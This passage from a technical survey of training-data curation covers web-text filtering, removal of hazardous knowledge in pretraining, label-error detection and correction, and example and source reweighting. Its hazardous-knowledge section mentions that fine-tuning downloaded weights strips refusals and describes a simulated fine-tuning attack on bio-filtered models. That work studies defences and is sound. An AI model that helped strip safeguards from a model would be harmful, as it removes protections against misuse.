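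They also found that repeating some documents more than others can improve the model. From a pool only twice the size of the training budget, they got a Core score of 41.2 by using up to five copies of the best documents and progressively fewer of lower-quality ones, compared with 40.4 when they used as many different good documents as possible. When the pool was much larger than the budget, they didn't need to repeat documents.

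In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) studied German, which has hundreds of billions of tokens of web text, compared with trillions in English. From 496 million German web documents, they kept the 5 per cent that three classifiers labelled coherent, informative and educational, which came to 28 billion tokens. They trained models on this core for 100 billion tokens, or 3.6 epochs, and compared them with models trained for one pass over a random 100 billion tokens from the full collection.

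Models trained on the core scored higher than those trained on random text, by an average of 4.89 points over six benchmarks at 350 million parameters and 5.14 points at 1 billion. The smaller model trained on the core still had a large lead at 200 billion tokens, or 7.2 epochs, but its score had risen by only 0.92 points since 100 billion tokens, while the larger model's had risen by 2.08. Starting with random text and finishing with the core worked less well than using the core throughout. Another team's filtered German dataset, repeated 4.8 times, did worse than the random text, so repetition helps only when the filter is good.

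The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Aynetdinov and colleagues gave each dataset its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The core's tokenizer produced 1.32 tokens per word of training text and the random sample's produced 1.49, so the same token budget covered about 13 per cent more words of the core. This difference is unlikely to explain the 5-point lead, but it may have added to it.

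### Why the studies disagree

The language-model studies all compare a broad dataset with a stricter selection from it. They differ in the number of training passes over each dataset and in the amount of filtered text per model parameter. In the table, the rows for Mohri and colleagues describe the point at which the unfiltered pool overtook RefinedWeb.

| Comparison | Epochs on the broad data | Epochs on the filtered data for the same number of tokens | Distinct filtered tokens per parameter | Better dataset |
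|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang, 12.6 billion parameters | 1 | 10 | 2 | Filtered |
| Aynetdinov, 350 million and 1 billion | Less than 1 | 3.6 to 7.2 | 28 to 80 | Filtered |
| Mohri, 1 billion, small pool | 1 | 8 | 0.09 | Unfiltered |
| Mohri, 1 billion, large pool | 10 | 77 | 1.3 | Unfiltered |

Training on the unfiltered pool gives a better model when there is very little filtered text for the model's size, or when the model has trained on that text dozens of times. Fang and colleagues expected this, and wrote that when data are much scarcer than compute, a few epochs of RefinedWeb will probably beat heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline. Total compute matters less. Their largest run used about 2 × 10²² FLOP, some thirty times as much as the run in the last row, but had far more text to train on.

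The choice of measure may add to the disagreement, but probably only slightly. Fang, Aynetdinov and their colleagues scored models on benchmarks, which classifier-based filters are known to favour. Mohri and colleagues mainly used the loss on general text, but they found roughly the same pattern on three easy benchmarks, with more noise.

Present training runs look more like the upper half of the table. Aynetdinov and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3 models as trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is less than a sixth of one epoch on the 240-trillion-token DCLM pool but more than nine epochs on DCLM-Baseline. A developer training at that scale still has to decide which text to leave out, but has good reason to filter less strictly than DCLM does. Su, Kong and colleagues aimed to do this in *Nemotron-CC*. They point out that filters which remove 90 per cent of the data leave too little for long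 training runs such as Llama 3.1's, which used 15 trillion tokens. They combined several classifiers, relied less on hand-written rules and had a model rephrase some of the text.

### Letting a language model prepare the text

A newer approach avoids much of the trade-off by getting more usable text out of each page. *ReScraper* (2026) trains one model to extract and clean the text of a page, and to rewrite some pages that it would otherwise delete. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both the extraction program and the filters with a language model. The model receives a page's raw HTML and a plain-language description of useful training data, then either turns the page into training text or discards it.

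This produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the DCLM recipe and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC from the same pool of Common Crawl pages. Liang compared the datasets by training models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and measuring bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a test text. Lower is better, and unlike loss per token, bits per byte doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Models trained on the new data had lower values than those trained on either alternative, by up to 12.9 per cent.

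Running a large language model on every page of the web would cost too much, so Liang trained a cascade of three much smaller models to imitate it, the largest with 68 million parameters. The cascade matched the large model on 94.6 per cent of decisions to keep or discard a page. It lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3 to 9.1 per cent for the two larger model sizes, most likely because it is cheaper to run and can therefore process more pages. The resulting dataset, Atlantic-CC, has 17.1 trillion tokens.

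This is strong evidence that the older pipelines discard useful text. It doesn't refute Mohri and colleagues, because the comparison was with other filtered datasets, not the raw pool, and the models were small compared with those in Mohri and colleagues' projection. If anything, the results agree, since both show that models can learn something useful from pages the DCLM filter rejects.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

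Some filters remove text about dangerous subjects so that a model learns less about them. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who can download its parameters can remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. Adding knowledge that the model never acquired is harder.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspect documents and ran a classifier only on those, so the filtering took a small fraction of the training compute. The filtered models did far worse on questions about biological threats and no worse on unrelated tests. To simulate an attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, for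 up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering individual tokens removed as much medical ability as filtering whole documents and did less damage to other abilities. The effect grew with model size. Their largest filtered models were as weak at medicine as unfiltered models trained with about a seven-thousandth of the compute.

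That last result is encouraging, because Mohri and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect the opposite. If large models can learn from documents with the words in random order, they might also learn a good deal from the small amount of harmful text that a safety filter misses. A quality filter can let through one bad page in a hundred with little harm, but the same error rate may be too high for a safety filter, especially if training repeats the data many times.

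Filtering also does not protect against information that reaches the model later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous material when it appeared in the prompt, as it could if the model had a search tool. They recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

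## Finding and correcting wrong labels

Software can help find and correct wrong labels. It works best when errors are scattered, and can fail badly when annotators keep making the same mistake.

### Kinds of label noise

Researchers describe label noise by P(ỹ | x, y), the probability that an input x whose true class is y has the recorded label ỹ.

- Random noise depends on neither x nor y, and every wrong class is equally likely. A slip of the mouse is an example.
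- Class-dependent noise depends on y. Annotators are more likely to call a tiger a cheetah than a CD player. In its extreme form, pairflip noise, all the errors in one class go to a single other class.
- Example-dependent noise also depends on x. A tiger in fog gets more wrong labels than one in sunlight.
- In real disagreement there is no single y. A photograph may show two animals, or a sentence may have two meanings.

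Random label noise interferes least with learning. With ten classes and 40 per cent random noise, 60 per cent of tiger photographs still have the label "tiger", and each wrong label appears on about 4 per cent. Pairflip noise gives all the mislabelled photographs of a class the same wrong label, so at the same rate 40 per cent of tiger photographs have the label "cheetah".

Human errors are not random, and some images evidently mislead several people. A single annotator mislabels 17.2 per cent of CIFAR-10N's images. If three such annotators erred independently, two or more would be wrong on only 7.9 per cent of images, but their majority vote is wrong on 9.0 per cent, according to *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

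### Confident learning

Confident learning is a widely used method for finding wrong labels. It needs only the recorded labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities.

1. Split the data into several parts. Train a model on all but one part, use it to predict the part left out, and repeat for each part. Every example then has out-of-sample probabilities, from a model that could not have memorised its label.
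2. Set a threshold for each class: the average probability of that class among the examples labelled with it.
3. Give each example a likely label, which is the class whose probability exceeds its threshold. If several do, take the most probable. If none does, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples by given label and likely label, then scale each row up to the full number of examples with that given label. The cells where the two labels differ estimate the number of errors.
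5. For each given label, list that many suspects, starting with the examples whose given label has the lowest probability.

Suppose 600 images have the label "cat" and 400 have the label "dog", with thresholds of 0.8 for cats and 0.7 for dogs.

| Given label | Likely cat | Likely dog | Neither | Total | Estimated cats | Estimated dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 450 | 50 | 100 | 600 | 540 | 60 |
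| Dog | 16 | 304 | 80 | 400 | 20 | 380 |

In the first row, 50 of the 500 counted images are likely dogs, which scales up to 60 of the 600 images labelled "cat". The estimated noise rate is (60 + 20)/1,000, or 8 per cent. The suspected label errors are the 60 "cat" images with the lowest cat probability and the 20 "dog" images with the lowest dog probability.

Using a separate threshold for each class accounts for a model being more confident about some classes than others. An image labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.75 counts as a likely dog, but an image labelled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.75 counts as neither a likely cat nor a likely dog, because this model usually gives cats a cat probability above 0.75.

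The method assumes that label noise depends only on the true class. It also needs most labels to be right, because the model used to check them was trained on them.

### Errors in ten well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten image, text and audio datasets. They showed flagged examples to five paid online workers, who could choose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a sample of the flagged examples.

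On average, the workers confirmed 51 per cent of the flagged examples as errors. This gives an estimated average of at least 3.3 per cent wrong labels across the ten datasets, ranging from 0.15 per cent for MNIST to 10.12 per cent for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. In ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images. They agreed on a replacement label for only 1,428 of these. For the rest, a majority chose both labels or neither, or there was no majority.

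The estimate is a minimum because the workers never saw unflagged examples. Experts then reviewed 1,934 flagged and unflagged ImageNet images, and found errors in 41 per cent of the flagged images and 16 per cent of the unflagged ones. This puts ImageNet's error rate nearer 20 per cent than 6 per cent. However, only 3.2 per cent of the unflagged images had a clearly better label. Another 9.1 per cent fitted two labels, so much of the increase comes from images that one label can't describe.

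Correcting the test labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. The ranking reversed only on the images with corrected labels, where NASNet, a large network, fell from 1st to 29th and the small ResNet-18 rose from 34th to 1st. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 overall if such images made up 9 per cent of the test set instead of 2.9 per cent.

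They suggest that larger models learn the annotators' systematic mistakes more thoroughly. But the selection of images may also explain part of the reversal. A ResNet-50 picked out the images with suspect labels and suggested the replacements, which gave an advantage to models that classify images similarly. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to 2nd in the ranking.

### An audit that corrected both training and test labels

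RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. The best reported accuracy on it is 98.8 per cent. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), Larson and Leach had seven volunteers inspect every page over about two years. The dataset came without definitions of its categories, so they had to write their own.

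A check of a dataset of document pages found errors in 10.5 per cent of the labels. Of all the pages, 5.2 per cent fitted no category, 3.8 per cent belonged in a different category, and 1.5 per cent fitted more than one. The error rate was 1.5 per cent for résumés but 31 per cent for letters. Of the 3,878 relabelled letters, 84 per cent became memos.

Confident learning missed most of these errors. The reviewers found 11.8 per cent of the labels on the test pages wrong or doubtful, but confident learning estimated 2.0 to 6.0 per cent, depending on the model, and flagged at most 23 per cent of the bad labels. It flagged the fewest with LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the 11 models. The models had learned to classify certain memos as letters, so their predictions matched those wrong labels.

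Larson and Leach separated the effect of correcting test labels from that of correcting training labels. They relabelled 1,166 test pages and removed 3,553 that were ambiguous or fitted no category. They first scored the existing models on the corrected test set, which changed the measurement but not the models. They then retrained the models on corrected data and scored them again. They also tested the models on 1,002 pages from other sources.

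| Model | Original test set | Corrected test set | Corrected test set, after retraining | Other sources | Other sources, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 (text, layout and image) | 94.8 | 94.6 | 97.5 | 83.7 | 97.2 |
| BERT (text) | 92.3 | 93.1 | 95.7 | 86.6 | 91.7 |
| ResNet-50 (image) | 90.9 | 91.7 | 94.3 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 88.9 | 91.2 | 93.4 | 84.6 | 85.7 |
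| SigLIP (never trained on RVL-CDIP) | 56.2 | 61.3 | – | 92.3 | – |

Correcting only the test set slightly lowered LayoutLMv3's accuracy. On the 1,166 relabelled pages, it predicted the old label 76 per cent of the time and the new one 16 per cent. The word-frequency classifier predicted the old label 57 per cent of the time. Models had therefore scored higher on the original test set by reproducing errors they learned in training. Models that never trained on RVL-CDIP, such as SigLIP, had not learned those errors, and their scores rose by 3 to 6 points after the correction.

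Retraining on the corrected labels then added 2 to 3 points on the corrected test set. More than a third of the original test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data, and on the rest, retraining added 1.2 to 2.3 points. The gains were often much larger on pages from other sources, where nearly all of LayoutLMv3's gain came from handwritten pages. It recognised 16 to 31 per cent of these when trained on the original labels and 93 per cent when trained on the corrected ones.

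Of the 320,000 training pages, about 13,100 got a new label and 23,400 were dropped. No experiment separates the two changes, so these gains cannot be attributed to relabelling alone. Larson and Leach also used the same written definitions to correct the training labels and to label the pages from other sources. Some of the improvement may therefore be better agreement with their definitions, especially for pairs like letters and memos, where the boundary is partly a matter of convention.

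### Correcting only the answer key

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), Brunello, Curaba and colleagues audited two datasets that test whether a model can translate English into first-order logic, a formal language of statements such as "for every x, if x is a cat then x is an animal". Each label is a reference formula. Two reviewers checked 275 FOLIO items and 100 MALLS items, and found wrong formulas in 42.5 per cent of the FOLIO items and 42 per cent of the MALLS items.

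The FOLIO figure depends partly on how errors are counted. FOLIO's 275 items include 73 stories that average six sentences, and a mistake in one sentence makes the whole story count as wrong. Even so, a model that translated every item perfectly would have been marked wrong on a large share of both sets.

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
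| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5 | 58.5 | 52.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 | 49.0 | 68.0 |

Nobody retrained these models, so the gains of 11 to 23 points don't measure improvement in them. Some of the gain may come from an easier task rather than better marking, because Brunello and colleagues also corrected each prompt's list of the logical symbols to use and their meanings.

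The reviewers also judged 18 per cent of the FOLIO items and 51 per cent of the MALLS items ambiguous, meaning that more than one formula was defensible. The test accepts only formulas equivalent to the reference, so even after the corrections it can mark a reasonable translation wrong. Gemma scored 82.7 on the unambiguous items in FOLIO and 93.9 on those in MALLS.

### Detecting errors from training

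A network tends to learn common patterns before it memorises individual exceptions, so mislabelled examples usually have a high loss early in training. Many detectors use this, and the simplest ranks examples by loss. Others use the margin, which is the score of the highest-scoring other class minus the score of the given label. Some detectors average their measure over every epoch.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared such detectors with each set to flag exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels that each detector missed. The method the paper proposes averages the model's probabilities over all epochs and then computes the margin. The confident learning column uses the version described above.

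| Dataset and noise | Loss at last epoch | Averaged probabilities, then margin | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 9.0 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% pairflip | 13.3 | 6.1 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pairflip | 49.3 | 17.7 | 63.1 |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% human | 15.8 | 12.6 | 16.5 |
| Clothing1M, 38% real | 32.3 | 28.4 | 38.4 |
| Food-101N, 19% real | 43.8 | 35.1 | 44.7 |

All three detectors did well on random noise, but confident learning did much worse on pairflip noise. Detectors would therefore do worse on many real datasets than in experiments that use only random noise. The averaged margin consistently ranked near the top, but other methods beat it in some settings, including several on tabular data.

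On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs from the web, missing 28.4 per cent of the errors would leave about 11 per cent of all labels wrong, even if a person corrected every true error on the list. Setting the length of the list by the noise rate also requires knowing that rate, and people seldom know it.

Sometimes only a finished model is available, and it has already memorised its wrong labels. Influence scores then miss these errors, just as they miss well-learned facts, because the factor 1 − p in the gradient is close to zero for both.

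Li and colleagues remove this factor in what they call a label-swap audit, which needs no clean labels:

1. Compute each example's gradient on chosen layers, make every entry positive and divide by the total. Gradients of (0.8, −0.2) and (0.008, −0.002) both become (0.8, 0.2), so the result keeps the pattern and discards the size.
2. Average these patterns over the examples with each given label.
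3. For each example, find the other class whose average pattern is most similar to its own.
4. Recompute the example's pattern as if it had that other label, and flag it if it fits the new class better than it fitted the old one.

They tested the audit on models that had memorised at least 99 per cent of their wrong labels. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, with one network, the audit rated a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one 96.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75.7 per cent when labels were ranked by loss. Over 11 datasets with that network, confident learning averaged 96.9 per cent on this measure and the audit 95.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. Confident learning needed four extra training runs, which took about 23 minutes, while the audit took 14 seconds. With class-dependent noise on CIFAR-100, the audit scored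 93.5 per cent and confident learning 69.1.

Someone who controls the training may not need to audit the finished model. On the same CIFAR-10N labels, the plain loss after two epochs scored 98.0 per cent, better than the audit. The audit also finds a smaller share of the errors between similar classes. On CIFAR-100N it found 28 per cent of the errors between related classes, compared with 54 per cent of those between unrelated ones.

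### Replacing the label

The usual way to correct a label is to ask several people and take the majority. This corrects individual slips, but it can't settle whether a memo on headed paper is a letter. Annotators need a written rule for that. A model's suggested label can also sway people. When Northcutt and colleagues compared reviewers on the same flagged images, online workers accepted the suggested label for 25 per cent of them and experts for 18 per cent. The experts more often chose neither the existing label nor the suggested one, and they spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 for the online workers.

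A cheaper method is to replace every flagged label with the model's prediction. Let P be the share of flagged labels that are really wrong, and c the share of those for which the prediction is right. Out of 100 replacements, 100Pc repair an error and 100(1 − P) spoil a correct label. Replacement does more good than harm only if

P > 1 / (1 + c)

In Li and colleagues' image experiments, about 94 per cent of the labels the audit flagged were wrong, and the audit proposed the correct class for a median of 73 per cent of wrong labels. At those rates, replacing 100 flagged labels would correct about 69, make 6 correct labels wrong and leave 25 still wrong.

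Automatically replacing the labels that confident learning flagged in RVL-CDIP would have made the dataset's labels worse. At most 57 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong, and only about a quarter of the wrong ones had a correct category to move to. Even at the highest prediction rate in the audit, 89 per cent, replacing 100 flagged labels would correct about 13 and spoil 43 that were already correct.

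Replacing flagged labels is also riskier in cleaner datasets. Suppose a detector flags 70 per cent of wrong labels and 3 per cent of right ones. If 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, 94 per cent of its flags are correct, but if only 1 per cent are wrong, that falls to 19 per cent. Brunello and colleagues tested the extreme case by having language models check and rewrite 213 logic formulas that were all already correct. The models introduced errors into up to 5 per cent of the dataset. On FOLIO, where errors were common, similar checks were useful for deciding which formulas a person should review first.

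Influence scores can also suggest a replacement. Changing the label of x from y to y′ amounts to removing one example and adding another, so

change in validation loss ≈ influence score of (x, y) − influence score of (x, y′)

and the best replacement is the label with the highest score. In the five-number example, the 12 has a score of −3.2 and a 2 has a score of +0.8, so changing the 12 to a 2 should lower the loss by 4.0. It actually falls by 2.0. The formula predicts the new mean exactly, because there are still five entries and the curvature is unchanged, but it again treats the curved validation loss as a straight line.

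In Yang and colleagues' experiment with altered test inputs, flipping the labels of the worst-scoring training examples recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that this can work. But the formula selects the label that most reduces the validation loss, which may not be the true one. RVL-CDIP's validation pages have about as many faulty labels as its test pages, so minimising the validation loss could change the labels of correctly labelled memos back to "letter".

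### Preferences and honest disagreement

Some of the preference labels used to train chatbots are mistakes. In Goodfire's experiment with OLMo 2, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in suspect pairs reduced harmful behaviour more than deleting the pairs did. In other cases, two careful people disagree about a label because they want different things.

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a short answer and 40 prefer a long one. A model trained on all 100 labels should predict a 60 per cent chance that a person prefers the short answer. If someone "corrects" the 40 minority labels by majority vote, the best prediction becomes 100 per cent. The cleaned data look more consistent, but they no longer show that many people wanted the long answer. A detector based on loss also wrongly flags the minority's labels, because they have the higher loss.

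In the position paper *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment research has concentrated on algorithms and underestimated the importance of data. They describe several reasons human feedback can be unreliable, and note that preferences can change over time or depend on context. They recommend improving how feedback is collected and verified, as well as cleaning it. They do not consider feedback from AI models a simple substitute, because it can fail to capture human values.

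A developer can't tell from a single recorded choice whether the annotator misread the question or held a minority view. The developer can ask the same person again to check for a mistake, or ask several people to see whether they disagree. If the developer keeps every vote, the model can learn from the disagreement. Clearer instructions, such as to judge accuracy before style, also resolve some disagreements. They make the labels more consistent by narrowing the question, but the developer has to decide whose standard to write down.

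## Reweighting examples and mixing sources

Weighting allows finer adjustments than trimming, which either keeps or drops each example. An example can count for half as much as the others, or five times as much. This helps when a label is doubtful, or when the training data contain too little of something that will appear in use. Developers can also weight whole sources, for example by choosing what share of a language model's training text should be code.

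With a weight w_i on each example, training minimises

(1/n) Σ w_i ℓ(z_i; θ)

Trimming is the special case in which the removed examples have a weight of 0 and the rest share one positive weight. The size of the weights matters as well as their ratios, because in plain gradient descent, doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Nikdan and colleagues require the weights to add up to n so that reweighting doesn't also change the size of the training steps.

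### Matching the conditions of use

Suppose a driving dataset has 900 images taken by day and 100 taken at night, but the car will drive equally often in both. The developer wants a low average loss in use, and has only the training images to measure it with. Multiplying and dividing by the training probability connects the two:

loss in use = Σ p_use(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p_train(x) × [p_use(x) / p_train(x)] × ℓ(x)

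The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. It is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for a day image and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a night image.

Half of the weighted loss now depends on just 100 images, so chance affects it more. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so n_eff is 360. If losses vary about as much on night images as on day images, the weighted average of the 1,000 images is as noisy as a plain average over 360. Balancing the data by deleting 800 day images would leave only 200 images. Collecting 100 more night images and recalculating the weights would raise n_eff to 655, while collecting 100 more day images would raise it only to 364.

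Importance weights correct only for a change in how often each kind of input appears. They assume that the right label for a given input is the same in training and in use.

The two probabilities are unknown for web text, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. If an ideal classifier gives a page probability s of coming from the reference set rather than the web, the page's importance weight is s/(1 − s). The recipes that scored 0.33 under such a quality classifier would get a weight of 0.5, and the mathematical proofs that scored 0.91 would get 10. Weighting the pages this way would reproduce the reference set's proportions of recipes and proofs, which a quality filter does not do.

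### Why large networks can ignore their weights

Weights determine how a model trades off examples that it cannot all fit. In the five-number example, the mean could not fit both the 2s and the 12, so lowering the weight on the 12 changed the mean. A network large enough to fit every example faces no such trade-off, because zero loss on every example is the minimum for any set of positive weights.

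The weights still affect how quickly the model fits the data. Suppose a network can fit the day and night images with separate parameters, and each step removes a share of the remaining error on each group equal to 0.1 times that group's weight. After five steps, 75 per cent of the error remains on day images and 3 per cent on night images. After 100 steps, less than half a per cent remains on either, and the weights have almost no effect on the finished model.

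Classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss behave similarly, although their loss never reaches zero. For an example classified correctly by a margin m, the loss is roughly e^(−m). Multiplying this loss by 5 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 5, or about 1.6. That reduction matters when margins are around 2, but training keeps increasing them, and at a margin of 100 it is negligible.

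*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) reported that weighting examples changed deep networks early in training, but that the effect shrank over later epochs. A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect, since a penalised network can't fit every example and the weights again influence which ones it fits best. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore it. Stopping early also preserves the effect. With either the penalty or early stopping, however, a weight of 5 no longer has a fixed meaning, because its effect depends on the strength of the penalty or the stopping time.

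In a later reply, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Ke Alexander Wang and colleagues (2021) attributed the problem to the loss function and proposed losses that fall as a power of the margin, such as m^(−k). Giving an example a weight of 5 is then equivalent to dividing its margin by 5^(1/k), however large the margin grows. Changing the loss changes the learner, so a method that depends on this fix is no longer purely data-centric.

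Trimming a suspected labelling error is safer than giving it a small weight, because a network that trains long enough will still memorise a mislabelled image with a weight of 0.1, only later than the other images. Trimming sets the weight to 0, so the image contributes no gradient.

### Learning the weights from a clean set

Importance weights need a known shift between training and use. When the trouble is wrong labels scattered through the data, a developer can instead learn the weights, using a small set of examples with trusted labels. *Learning to Reweight* (2018), by Ren and colleagues, and *Meta-Weight-Net* (2019), by Shu and colleagues, both look for the weights that give the trained model the lowest loss on the clean set. Solving this exactly would mean training a model to completion for every candidate set of weights. Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Select Pivotal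 Samples for Meta Re-weighting*, set out the shortcut, which updates the weights and the model together:

1. Take a trial training step with the current weights.
2. Compute the trial model's loss on the clean set, and how that loss would change with each training example's weight. Adjust the weights to lower it.
3. Go back to the parameters from before the trial step and take the real step with the new weights.

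In step 2, each training example's weight rises or falls in proportion to the plain dot product of its gradient and the clean set's gradient, which is recomputed as the model changes.

In one round of this on the five measurements, the model starts at the mean, θ = 4. Every weight starts at 1, the trusted measurement is 2, and the learning rate is 0.5 for both the model and the weights. The new weights for 1, 2, 3, 2 and 12 are 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.2 and 0.2, and the real step moves the model from 4 to 3.18. The 12 loses most of its weight, as it should. But the 1 now counts for more than either 2, although it is a worse measurement, because it pulls the model harder toward the trusted value. The weights measure how useful each example is at that moment, which is related to, but different from, whether its label is right.

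*Learning to Reweight* computes new example weights for each batch and sets negative ones to zero. *Meta-Weight-Net* trains a small second network that turns an example's loss into its weight. With either method, training takes about three times as long as usual. The trial step and the real step each take about as much computation as an ordinary training step, and differentiating the clean loss takes at least that much if the clean batch is as large as the training batch.

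The choice of clean examples can greatly affect test accuracy. Wu and colleagues built a toy problem with two classes, flipped 60 per cent of the training labels and allowed their method six clean examples. Since most of the training labels were wrong, only those six could show which class was which. Six random examples gave a test accuracy of 62.9 per cent and six chosen by their method gave 87.1, according to the paper's introduction (a figure caption gives 56.3 and 92.0). The method groups the training examples by gradient and picks one near the centre of each group for a person to check. It picks central examples because one whose gradient has little in common with the others' would barely change their weights.

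Weights can also overfit a small target set. Nikdan and colleagues, who compute weights by looking one training step ahead, tested their method on a linear model with 256 real images and 256 images of random noise. Without constraints, some weights were negative or very large, and the weights stopped being useful after a single step. The researchers then required non-negative weights with a fixed total and penalized the sum of their squares. The resulting weights beat equal weighting throughout training. When the total is fixed, the effective sample size n_eff depends only on the sum of squares, so the penalty in effect keeps n_eff from becoming too small.

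### Weighting by self-influence

Language-model pretraining has no labels to check and seldom has a clean set that represents everything the model should learn. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2023) scores examples by self-influence, the squared length of an example's gradient, which requires neither labels nor a clean set. In a trained model, text with shuffled words scored much higher than normal text in English, Hindi and Bengali, and so did text from an unusual domain.

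They first used the score as a filter. They trained a model on random text from mC4, a multilingual web dataset, then discarded the documents with the highest scores and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did better than the first on all five tasks they tried. A model trained after discarding the lowest-scoring documents did worse on all five, which is good evidence that the score is related to how useful a document is for training. But this approach requires pretraining twice.

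Their weighting method, PRESENCE, works during a single training run. It divides each batch into small groups, scores each group and standardises the scores. Group i gets a weight proportional to e^(τs_i), where s_i is its standardised score. For the first 100,000 steps τ is 1, so a group one standard deviation above the mean counts about 7.4 (e²) times as much as a group one below. After that τ is −1, which reverses the weighting. The reasoning matches the results on trimming, where a long gradient often means there is something to learn early in training but often means noise in a trained model.

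The table shows results after a million steps. The researchers fine-tuned each model on English examples and tested it in other languages too.

| Task | mT5-base | With PRESENCE | mT5-large | With PRESENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD (question answering) | 72.92 | 74.12 | 64.15 | 77.78 |
| MLQA (question answering) | 64.71 | 65.40 | 51.61 | 70.40 |
| TyDi QA (question answering) | 49.23 | 53.17 | 58.75 | 62.33 |
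| XNLI (logical relation of two sentences) | 74.21 | 74.47 | 67.96 | 78.54 |
| WikiAnn (finding names) | 43.28 | 43.41 | 38.66 | 39.23 |

The average gain was 1.2 points for mT5-base and 9.4 for mT5-large. Without weighting, mT5-large scored below mT5-base on four of the five tasks, and it trained with half the batch size. A problem with that unweighted run is a likelier explanation for the larger gain than the one Thakkar and colleagues suggest, that a larger model produces more reliable scores. PRESENCE may have stabilized a poor training run, which is useful but isn't evidence about which text should get more weight.

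The gains for the smaller model are also fragile. After 200,000 steps, weighting changed the MLQA and XNLI scores by less than 0.2 points and lowered the TyDi QA score by 2.6 points, though it improved all three when fine-tuning included translated examples. The weighted and unweighted models trained for the same number of steps, which took 30 per cent longer with weighting. The method weighted examples in groups of 128, so it could not single out one bad document. The weights also depend on the state of the model at each step, so they could not be saved and reused for another learner.

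### Setting the share of each source

A developer with billions of documents can more easily set one weight per source than one per document. If source k has share p_k and average loss L_k, training minimises Σ p_k L_k(θ). Sampling a source more often has the same expected effect as giving its loss a higher weight, but a small source then runs out sooner and its documents are repeated. *FastMix* applies the clean-set method to the shares, so it has far fewer weights to learn. During training, it alternates between updating the model and updating the shares based on validation results.

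Adding loss weights to a sampled mixture can help a lot. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) trained pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same sampled text, adding loss weights for one model in each pair. With 120 billion tokens, the weights raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 37.00 to 50.57, but raised MMLU only from 33.97 to 34.36. On another mixture, the weighted model scored 41.55 on GSM8K after 120 billion tokens, while the unweighted model scored only 29.72 after 240 billion. The effect of the weights did not fade here, as expected, since the models were far from fitting every token. These comparisons don't show whether sampling more mathematics would have worked as well.

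DoReMi, introduced by Xie and colleagues in 2023, was an influential early method for setting shares automatically. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes it as learning the shares with a small proxy model and then training a larger model on them. First, a small reference model trains on some initial mixture. A proxy of the same size then trains while DoReMi tracks its excess loss, which is how much worse it does than the reference on each source. Sources with a high excess loss gain share. If two sources start at 50 per cent each, with excess losses of 0.4 and 0.1, multiplying the shares by e^0.4 and e^0.1 and rescaling gives 57 and 43 per cent. The final mixture averages the shares over the whole proxy run. Using excess loss avoids giving more weight to text that no model could predict. DoReMi aims to avoid badly neglecting any source, and it needs no target task.

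RegMix, published in 2025, replaced this with a survey of many mixtures:

1. Draw several hundred random mixtures, centred on the amount of text each source really has.
2. Train a tiny model on each.
3. Fit a regression that predicts a model's loss on some target text from the shares it trained on.
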